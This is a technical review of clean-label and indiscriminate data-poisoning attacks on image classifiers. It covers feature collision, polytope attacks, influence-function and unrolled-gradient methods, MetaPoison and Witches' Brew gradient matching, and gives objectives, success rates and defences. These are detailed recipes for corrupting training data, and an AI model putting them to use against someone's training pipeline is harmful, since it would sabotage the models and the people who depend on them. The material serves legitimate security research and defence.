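Feature collision depends on knowing the frozen network, because two images with nearly the same features in one network may have quite different features in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore relaxed the objective by surrounding the target with several poisoned images in feature space, rather than moving each one onto it.

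They prove that every linear classifier that labels all the poisoned images "ship" also labels the target "ship" if and only if the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisoned ones, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope. Suppose two poisoned ships have features $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and the target, a frog, has features $(2,0)$. A linear classifier's score at the target is the average of its scores at the two ships, so if both are positive, the target's score is positive too. A single poisoned ship at $(2,1)$ would be closer to the target, but a horizontal line could separate them.

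The attacker does not know the victim's network and instead optimizes over $m$ substitute networks $\phi^{(1)},\dots,\phi^{(m)}$:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\{u_j\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(t)-\sum_{j=1}^k c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(u_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(t)\|_2^2},$$

where the weights $c^{(i)}_j$ are non-negative and sum to 1 in each network, and no pixel of any $u_j$ moves by more than a fixed limit. Each network has its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each.

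Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The victim trained the last layer of a frozen network on 500 images, five of them poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship. They used 18 substitute networks and repeated the test with 50 frogs. Feature collision, adapted to use the same substitutes, succeeded at most half the time against each of eight victim networks. The convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. It also worked, with varying success, when the substitutes and the victim's network had learned from entirely different images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, about fifty times Koh and Liang's limit.

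In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that once the target is just inside the polytope, moving it further in does not improve the objective. The target therefore tends to stay near the edge and may fall outside in the victim's network. They fixed all the weights at $1/k$, which places the target near the centre and removes the slowest part of the computation. Against frozen networks, the attack was 11 times faster and its average success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher. When they designed the poisoned images using several photographs of one object, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of new photographs of that object, over 16 points more than with a single photograph.

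### Later tests against frozen networks

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared these attacks under common conditions. The original experiments often used the same images to pretrain the network and to train the last layer. This was probably also true of the dog and fish experiments, since pretrained Inception weights normally come from ImageNet. The benchmark used separate images for the two steps, limited the change to each pixel to 8 levels out of 255, and chose targets at random. The attacker altered 1% of the images used to train the last layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs. The table shows the attacks' success rates when the attacker knew the frozen network and when the victim used a different one.

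| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, other network | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

Whether the attacker knew the victim's network mattered more than which attack they chose. The polytope methods were designed to transfer to other networks, but they hardly did so in this benchmark, where the attacker designed the images against one network instead of the 18 that Zhu and colleagues used. The benchmark did not include Koh and Liang's attack, so we can't tell from it how influence functions would have ranked.

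Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the "clean" images were sometimes visibly damaged. In a reproduction of the original settings, feature collision made a picture of a cat unrecognizable. They also varied the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned, and saw no consistent trend. This does not test Koh and Liang's expectation about larger datasets, because the number of poisoned images grew with the number of clean ones.

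*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) also looks for poisoned images in feature space, by comparing each training image with its nearest neighbours. A poisoned frog among airplanes stands out because its label differs from theirs. Aghakhani and colleagues found that this defence could stop both polytope attacks completely, but it had to remove 5% of the training data to catch the 1% that was poisoned. It can also fail if the poisoned images outnumber the clean images of the target's class.

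### When the victim retrains the feature layers

These attacks need the features to stay fixed during training. Shafahi and colleagues tested what happens when the features change by continuing to train every layer of a small network pretrained on CIFAR-10. A single poisoned frog image, whose features had been made to match an airplane's, had no effect. The early layers adjusted until the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed close to those of other airplanes, and the final decision boundary barely moved.

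To keep the target and the poisons together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images before optimizing them. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs. It succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence, compared with 53% of random airplanes. In this setting, the network moved the target's features towards the wrong class instead of rotating its decision boundary. A watermark that strong stretches the meaning of "clean-label", though they report it is often hard to notice in such small images.

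Zhu and colleagues' attack almost never worked in this setting when applied only to the last layer's features. Applying the same objective to several layers raised the success rate above 60% against networks whose architecture was among the substitutes, but the attack still rarely transferred to GoogLeNet, whose design is rather different. Aghakhani and colleagues' version improved on the convex polytope attack by an average of 26.75 percentage points here, a much larger gain than with frozen layers.

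All of these victim networks started from pretrained weights. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained victims from random weights instead, the feature collision and convex polytope attacks succeeded in at most 4% of trials. Attacks on networks trained from scratch, beginning with *MetaPoison* (2020), had to take the training process into account.

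## Why the method weakens against deep networks

When a victim trains every layer of a network from random weights, the attacker can still compute the perturbation influence of each pixel, but several assumptions behind the formula no longer hold. Attacks of this kind have also done much less damage to such networks than to linear models. This may be because the attacker's gradient poorly predicts how the network will respond, or because a small share of poisoned data can hardly change the network, however well the attacker chooses it.

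### Accuracy of the estimates in small and large networks

Koh and Liang tested the influence formula on a network that did not meet its assumptions. The network had seven sets of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, but only 2,616 parameters. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits on a tenth of the usual training images. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added 0.01 times the identity matrix to it. They then removed, one at a time, the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified test image. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

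Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same kind of test on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual changes for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The networks range from 2,600 parameters at the top to about 25 million at the bottom.

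| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so small differences between cells mean little. But the gap on digits between the small network and the larger ones is too wide to dismiss.

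The influence estimates were unreliable even for the small network. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38 across test images, and it was much lower for training images with modest influence than for the most influential ones. An attacker can trust the estimates mainly for images that already have a large influence on the model. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation for the highest-loss image fell from 0.95 to 0.41. But VGG13 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had slightly higher correlations for the highest-loss image without weight decay.

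All of these tests remove training images, but an attacker changes their pixels. Estimating the effect of a pixel change uses the same inverse Hessian and also the mixed second derivative, which the tests do not check.

### Training that stops early

Network training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. After Koh and Liang had trained a small network for 500,000 steps, another 500,000 steps, each using all the training images, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

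Early stopping also makes it hard to test the formula. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and chose two test images at random. They removed influential training images one at a time, continued training for two more passes through the data, and found correlations below 0.15. But when they continued training for two passes without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one image in 1.2 million could easily have a smaller effect than that, so the low correlations reflect noise in the retrained models as well as any error in the formula. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the poor estimates unclear and examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate them.

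### Many minima, and a random seed that picks one

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the random starting weights and the order of the data determine which one training reaches.

Adding a second feature to the one-parameter example shows why this matters. The model becomes $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. The clean points are $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(2,0)$ with label 2, and the poisoned point is $(1,0)$ with label $-1$. Training gives $\theta_1=0.667$ as before, but $\theta_2$ stays at its random starting value because the second feature is zero at every training point.

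Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss on a test point $(1,1)$ with label 1. If the victim's $\theta_2$ starts at 0.1, the model predicts 0.767, which is too low. If the attacker's copy starts at 0.5, it predicts 1.167, which is too high. The gradient of the test loss has opposite signs in the two models, so the attacker will push the poisoned point in the direction that helps the victim. The attacker can't detect this from the training loss, because it is the same for both models.

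### A Hessian without an inverse

In this example, the loss has curvature 2 along $\theta_1$ and 0 along $\theta_2$, so its Hessian has no inverse. In a network that has not reached a minimum, the loss can also curve downward in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues. Practitioners deal with both problems by adding a damping term, $\rho$ times the identity matrix, to the Hessian. Many also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual classification losses are.

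Damping makes the formula computable, but the answer can depend heavily on $\rho$. Suppose the attacker raises the second feature of the poisoned point from 0 to 0.01. The training loss then has a gradient of about 0.0056 along $\theta_2$. The formula divides this by the curvature, which is just $\rho$ after damping. The predicted drop in $\theta_2$ is therefore 0.56 with $\rho=0.01$ and 5.6 with $\rho=0.001$. A victim that trained to the new minimum would end up at $\theta_2=-200$, because this value fits the poisoned point exactly and lets $\theta_1$ return to 1.

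The damped estimate describes the effect of continuing training for a short time. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would move $\theta_2$ by about $-0.56$ in 10,000 steps, the same amount as the estimate with $\rho=0.01$. An attacker who knows how long the victim will continue training could choose the damping accordingly, but this only helps if the victim starts from the parameters the attacker already has.

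### What damped influence estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a change near the trained parameters, while retraining starts again from the initial ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the parameters near their old values.
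3. The non-convergence gap arises because retraining also improves a model that had not finished training.
4. The linearization error is the difference between a curve and its tangent.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" divides the gap between the influence-function estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts, and measures each for several kinds of model, including logistic regression, image networks and a small language model. In the neural networks, most of the gap came from starting at the trained weights instead of a new initialization, from the damping term that keeps the weights near their trained values, and from training that had not converged. The errors from linearizing the problem and from solving the linear system approximately were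 at least ten times smaller in most of these networks, so a better solver would not make the formula predict the result of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the damped formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x)$ the network's output. When the training point $z$ loses a small weight $\alpha$, the function gives the parameters

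$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta;z)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|_2^2 .$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new output for training point $i$ has moved from the old one. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The objective lets the network change its response to $z$ but penalizes changes to its other predictions or its weights. The parameters $\theta_s$ minimize this objective at $\alpha=0$ even if training stopped early, so the premise of a zero gradient holds again.

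Bae and colleagues compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with three ways of actually removing a digit from the training set:

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
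| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the first column scatter around zero. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions instead accurately estimate a different quantity, and they include data poisoning among its uses. That use is plausible against a victim that briefly fine-tunes a known network, but the argument doesn't extend to a victim that starts from random weights, as in the first column.

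Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch gave similar results to retraining from the trained parameters, so the size of the warm-start gap seems to depend on the experiment. Later work has largely adopted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix for this reason. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as the exact influence on a different object. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

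### Many poisoned points at once

An attacker with a 3% budget on 50,000 images adds 1,500 poisoned points, and the formula's error can grow with the number of points even in a linear model. In the earlier one-parameter model, with 100 copies each of the clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, adding one point $(5,-1)$ lowers the slope by 0.057, and the formula predicts 0.060. Adding six such points, or 3% of the clean data, lowers the slope by 0.277, but the formula predicts 0.360. The overestimate grows from 5% to 30% because the six points add curvature that the original Hessian doesn't include.

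In a linear model, retraining between steps corrects the error in the influence estimates. Basu and colleagues cite work by Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang (2019) on removing groups of training points as evidence that the estimates stay accurate for fairly large changes when the loss is convex. But Bae and colleagues found that, in a fully connected network trained on digits, the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more training examples. The warm-start gap also grew, since a larger change to the data is more likely to change which minima exist.

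This makes the formula difficult to check. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images on ImageNet, because the effect of removing a single image is too small to distinguish from noise. But a group large enough to have a measurable effect may be too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

### Tracing poisoned points from their effects

Defenders use the same formula in reverse, starting with a misclassified test input and looking for the training points with the most influence on it. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on ResNet-18 networks after two backdoor attacks with false labels and *Witches' Brew*, a targeted attack with correct labels. The attacker usually altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 or 0.25% in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defender knew one affected test image.

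Li and colleagues computed influence scores with two leading methods, EKFAC and TRAK, and marked every training image that scored above a threshold as poisoned. They report that both methods often failed to find the poisoned images. In one example, EKFAC found only a few poisoned images and flagged many clean ones, so retraining without the flagged images left the attack in place and lowered accuracy.

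Li and colleagues' own method also uses EKFAC scores, but it measures how they change. The defender blurs, rotates or recolours the affected test image, gives it a random label and computes the scores again. In a test with 125 poisoned and 49,875 clean images, the poisoned images' scores fell consistently after each change, while the clean images' scores showed no clear trend. The method flags a training image if its score drops sharply under nearly all the changes. They report that it removed the effects of the poison better than the other methods in every setting.

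The scores evidently contain information about the poisoned points, even though a simple ranking often misses them. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because a defender must find a few hundred images among 50,000, whereas an attacker only needs a direction that raises the test loss on average.

### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the training steps, a method known as unrolling. If the victim trains by gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step is

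$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;D).$$

The poisoned point affects every step, and each effect carries over into all later ones. Let $a_t$ be the gradient of the final test loss with respect to the parameters at step $t$, and let $d$ collect the gradient with respect to the poisoned point's features. After $T$ steps, the attacker sets $a_T=g$ and $d=0$ and then works backwards:

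$$d\leftarrow d-\frac{\eta}{N}M_t^\top a_{t+1},\qquad a_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}.$$

Here $M_t$ and $H_t$ are the mixed second derivative and the Hessian at $\theta_t$. The attacker needs only their products with vectors.

In the one-parameter example with clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and a poisoned point $(1,-1)$, unrolling approaches the influence formula's answer as the number of steps grows. Starting from the trained slope with $\eta=0.1$, one step gives a gradient of 0.026, ten steps give 0.116, and sixty steps give 0.130, which matches the formula. In a direction with no curvature, the unrolled sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, with no division by zero. Unrolling doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum or that the minimum is unique. But it describes a single training run, so a victim with a different random seed may respond differently.

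The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. Storing them for a network with 25 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps would take a terabyte. Muñoz-González and colleagues recompute them by reversing the training steps, adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. With plain gradient descent, the recomputed parameters are slightly off, because the original step used the gradient at $\theta_t$ and the backward pass has only $\theta_{t+1}$. They also keep the number of steps $T$ small, between 60 and 200 for most of their models.

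The first attacks targeted spam filters trained on only 100 emails. Poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear models to as much as 30%, and that of a small network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. On a similar task with ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Poisoning points designed against a linear model also noticeably harmed the network, but points designed against the network harmed the linear models much less.

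Muñoz-González and colleagues also trained a larger, convolutional network, with more than 450,000 parameters, on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poisoned images raised its error only slightly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while flipping labels at random raised it to only 2.1%. Poisoned images designed against the logistic regression had no effect on the network. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes the attack on neural networks as ineffective, with a loss of accuracy below 1%.

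The poisoned images for logistic regression had visibly changed, but those for the convolutional network looked the same as the originals. The tiny changes to the network's images had almost no effect on its error, so the search may have stalled near its starting point. Muñoz-González and colleagues compare these images to adversarial examples, but in adversarial examples tiny changes have a large effect.

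### Attacks on full datasets

Small training sets make poisoning look easier than it is. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that two earlier attacks on classifiers of handwritten 1s and 7s weakened as the training set grew, even with the poisoning fraction fixed at 3%. They therefore tested attacks on complete datasets and trained every victim model from scratch on the poisoned data.

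The total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) attack uses the perturbation influence, which it computes with conjugate gradients. It differs from earlier attacks in two ways. First, the attacker does not wait for training to converge, but alternates one step on the poisoned data with 20 training steps for a copy of the victim. Second, the attacker trains another network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, so that all the poisoned points change together. This network is first trained to reproduce the clean images, and the labels stay the same throughout.

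The table shows the drop in test accuracy on all ten digits at $\epsilon=3\%$, in percentage points. The min-max attack is the improved version by Koh and colleagues.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max with decoy parameters | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
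| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

TGDA raised the convolutional network's error from 0.87% to 1.98% in 75 hours. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Flipping labels lowered it by 0.16 points. *MetaPoison*, which was designed for targeted attacks, lowered it by 2.05 points when Lu and colleagues adapted it to this task.

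### A wrong gradient or a network that is hard to move

Some of this evidence suggests that the gradient is part of the problem. For many networks, influence estimates barely correlate with the results of retraining, and the attacker's copy of the model may reach a different minimum from the victim's. But early results also underestimated how much an attacker can damage a network. With the same budget and the same convolutional network, TGDA did about twelve times as much damage as the back-gradient attack. TGDA's gradient also relies on the inverse Hessian, so the influence formula can still be useful when its premises are violated. Moving many points together and training the copy for longer between steps may matter more than an accurate inverse.

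Other results suggest that the networks themselves are harder to poison. Flipping labels, which uses no gradient, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 1.52 points but barely affected the two digit-classification networks. Unrolling avoids several of the influence method's false assumptions but did little damage to the larger networks. Shafahi and colleagues designed their poisoned frog without influence functions, and it also had no effect once the victim retrained the feature layers.

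Spare parameters partly explain this resistance. In the example with two features, the poisoned point $(1,0)$ pulls $\theta_1$ from 1 down to 0.667. If the attacker instead places it at $(1,1)$, the victim can fit all three training points exactly with $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=-2$. The poisoned point then has no effect on predictions for ordinary inputs, whose second feature is zero. But the model predicts $-1$ for a test point at $(1,1)$, so the attacker can still cause errors on inputs that resemble the poisoned one. A network that can fit poisoned points in this way may resist indiscriminate attacks and still be vulnerable to targeted ones.

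The poisoning fraction also limits which parameters an attacker can reach, however accurate the gradients are. Lu, Kamath and Yu studied this limit in a second paper (2023). A simple version follows from the condition behind decoy parameters, that the poisoned points' gradients cancel those of the clean data. In the earlier example with 200 clean points, if the attacker may add points with label $-1$ and a feature between $-3$ and $3$, the lowest slope the attacker can reach with 3% poisoned data is 0.87. Reaching a slope of 0 would require 83%. In a deep network, the attack can fail even if the gradients cancel, because the victim's training may end at different parameters.

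The two explanations are hard to separate, because an attack could fail either because the network resists poisoning or because the attack searched poorly. A better search than TGDA might do more damage. The type of model is not the only factor, since TGDA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by twice as many points as it did for logistic regression on digits. For targeted attacks, there is less reason to think that deep networks are resistant, because later methods that replace the influence gradient succeed against networks trained from scratch.

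## What replaced exact influence for networks trained from scratch

The influence formula describes how a single trained model shifts when its training data change slightly. A victim model trained from random weights passes through thousands of parameter settings and ends at one the attacker cannot predict. Attacks that work against such victims drop at least one of the formula's assumptions, such as a converged minimum or an invertible Hessian. Most of the attacks below are targeted, meaning the attacker wants one test image to receive a chosen wrong label.

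### Two training steps on many networks

*MetaPoison* gives up the premise that training has reached a minimum. Write $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the loss on the target image when it carries the attacker's wrong label, so that a low value means success for the attacker. Starting from the parameters $\theta_0$ of a partly trained network, the attacker takes two ordinary training steps on data that include the poisoned images,

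$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0;D),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1;D),$$

and differentiates $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$ with respect to the pixels of those images. Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled training in the same way, but over 60 to 200 steps.

Two unrolled steps capture only part of the effect. In the earlier one-parameter example, one unrolled step gave a gradient of 0.026, a fifth of the full value of 0.130. *MetaPoison* justifies truncating early by arguing that, under mild conditions, the error of a truncated gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while numerical error grows with every step. Unrolling many steps also overfits the poisoned images to one training run.

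The attacker knows neither the victim's random starting weights nor the order in which the victim's training data will be used. Poisoned images designed on a single network overfitted to that network's weights and failed to steer a new one. The attacker therefore uses 24 networks, each trained for a different number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and updates the images with the average gradient over all of them. Between updates, every network trains for one more epoch on clean data. A network that reaches the last epoch starts again from new random weights, so the poisoned images have to work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

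The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and victims trained from scratch. The attacker altered images of dogs so that the victim would label one particular bird "dog", or images of frogs so that it would label one particular airplane "frog". The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and could also apply a small overall shift in colour. For each pair of classes, the experiment covered ten target images and trained six victims per target, using a different random seed for each victim. With 500 altered images, or 1% of the data, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision, the strongest kind of attack on frozen networks at the time, never succeeded. Accuracy on other images hardly changed unless the attacker altered 10% of the data.

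The altered images also worked on networks that the attacker had not used to design them. Images designed on a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two quite different networks, but images designed on a VGG13 succeeded much less often on a ResNet20. *MetaPoison* also reports success rates above 15%, with as little as 0.5% of the data altered, on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training procedure from the user.

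The attacker can write any differentiable goal into $L_{\text{adv}}$, so the method can do more than pull a target into the class of the poisoned images. In one variant, the attacker altered images of birds to make the victim misclassify another bird, and all 20 victims did. The same attack on airplanes succeeded 95% of the time. Both tests altered 10% of the training images, far more than most attackers could realistically control.

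The method also works differently from feature collision. When a victim fine-tuned a known network, the poisoned images' features did not lie on top of the target's. Instead, fine-tuning pushed the target's features across the class boundary, towards the poisoned images' class. *MetaPoison* suggests that defences based on comparing each image with its neighbours may therefore work less well, but does not test this.

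The drawback is the amount of computation. Each poisoned image needs $2\times2\times60\times24=5{,}760$ forward and backward passes, and producing 500 images took about six hours on a graphics card. *Witches' Brew* estimates that producing a single poisoned version of ImageNet, which has more than a million images, would take over 500 days.

### Matching gradients without the Hessian

*Witches' Brew* removes most of this cost by giving up the inverse Hessian altogether. A training step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, so it changes the attacker's loss by about

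$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D).$$

The attacker's loss falls whenever its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples. The influence formula has $H^{-1}$ between two such gradients. Replacing $H^{-1}$ with a multiple of the identity matrix leaves a multiple of their inner product. This treats every direction in parameter space as equally easy to move in.

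The attacker takes one network trained on clean data, holds its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and changes the pixels of the poisoned images $u_1,\dots,u_P$ to minimize

$$\mathcal B=1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top\sum_j\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;u_j,y_j)}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;u_j,y_j)\big\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the sum of the poisoned images' gradients. $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles. The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary enormously during training. The only training images it uses are the poisoned ones, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set or any retraining between updates.

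If the victim trained only a last layer for two classes, each image's gradient would be its feature vector times a number. Aligning gradients would then mean making a weighted sum of the poisoned images' features point in the same direction as the target's features, which is close to the goal of the polytope attacks. Gradient matching extends this to the weights of every layer, so it does not need the earlier layers to stay fixed.

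A small share of poisoned images can be enough because most clean images are nearly unrelated to the target. Suppose a clean image's gradient has an average inner product of $-0.001$ with the target's gradient, and a poisoned image's gradient averages $0.5$. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the overall average is $0.99\times(-0.001)+0.01\times0.5\approx0.004$. This is positive, so each small training step lowers the attacker's loss.

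*Witches' Brew* turns this argument into a convergence result. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients and $\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change, a step lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$ when

$$\eta\,\Lambda<\cos\varphi\;\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

(The paper inverts the ratio of the two lengths.) If the cosine stays above some positive value for the rest of training, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero. Continued alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters. In an experiment with a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the early epochs on clean data.

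The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, the order of its data or its data augmentation (the random shifts, crops and mirror images that victims commonly apply during training). The attack succeeded every time against victims that did not use augmentation and 32.5% of the time against victims that did. When the attacker applied random augmentation while designing the images and differentiated through it, that rate rose to 91.25%.

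The next table compares four methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered. Each figure comes from ten target images and eight newly trained victim networks per target.

| Method | Six-layer network, changes up to 32 levels | ResNet-18, changes up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35% | 42.5% |

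Some of these rates have standard errors above 10 percentage points, but the rates of the feature-based methods fell by far more than that on the deeper network. *MetaPoison* ran as a complete method, whereas the two feature-based objectives ran inside the gradient-matching procedure and so benefited from its augmentation.

On ImageNet, the attack took less than four hours on a graphics card, starting from a publicly available network. Altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 levels per pixel made newly trained ResNet-18 victims mislabel the target 80% of the time. The attack was weaker on the commercial service that *MetaPoison* had tested. With altered ImageNet images, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in every run.

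Filters did little better than random guessing against this attack, because the poisoned images' features were spread out like those of clean images. Differentially private training, which limits each example's gradient and adds noise, reduced the attack's success. But getting success below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Results under a common test

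These success rates come from tests that the attacks' inventors designed. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of earlier attacks depended heavily on the test set-up. The convex polytope attack succeeded 88% of the time in a reproduction of its original fine-tuning set-up, but only 19% of the time with standard data augmentation. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and to 7% if the target image was mirrored after the attacker had designed the poison.

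The common test for training from scratch therefore uses fixed conditions. On CIFAR-10, the attacker changes pixel values in 500 images by at most 8 levels and knows one architecture, a ResNet-18. The victims are a ResNet-18, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, each trained for 200 epochs with augmentation, and the score is averaged over 100 randomly chosen combinations of target and poisoned class. On TinyImageNet, the attacker alters 250 images and the victim is a VGG16, with 25 trials.

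| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

Two backdoor attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and never on TinyImageNet. The tests did not include *MetaPoison*. Gradient matching is clearly the strongest of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, but its lower score on TinyImageNet means little, because the top two scores there each come from 25 trials and have a standard error of nearly 10 points.

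The 26% score is far below the 90% in the previous table, partly because the limit on pixel changes is tighter and partly because two of the three victims use architectures unknown to the attacker. *Witches' Brew* ran the same benchmark and reports each victim separately: 45% on the ResNet-18, 36% on the MobileNetV2 and 8% on the VGG11. When the attacker designed the images on six networks, two of each architecture, the VGG11 figure rose to 35% and the average to about 41%. The success rate therefore drops much less than the benchmark average suggests when the attacker can guess a few likely architectures.

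### Exact gradients through replayed training

Both methods above use a rough gradient because an exact one seemed too computationally demanding. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes the exact gradient of a trained network's loss with respect to its training data by differentiating through the whole training run. The network doesn't have to reach a minimum, and the method doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Training must be deterministic, with the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice fixed, so that rerunning it from a saved state reproduces the same later states.

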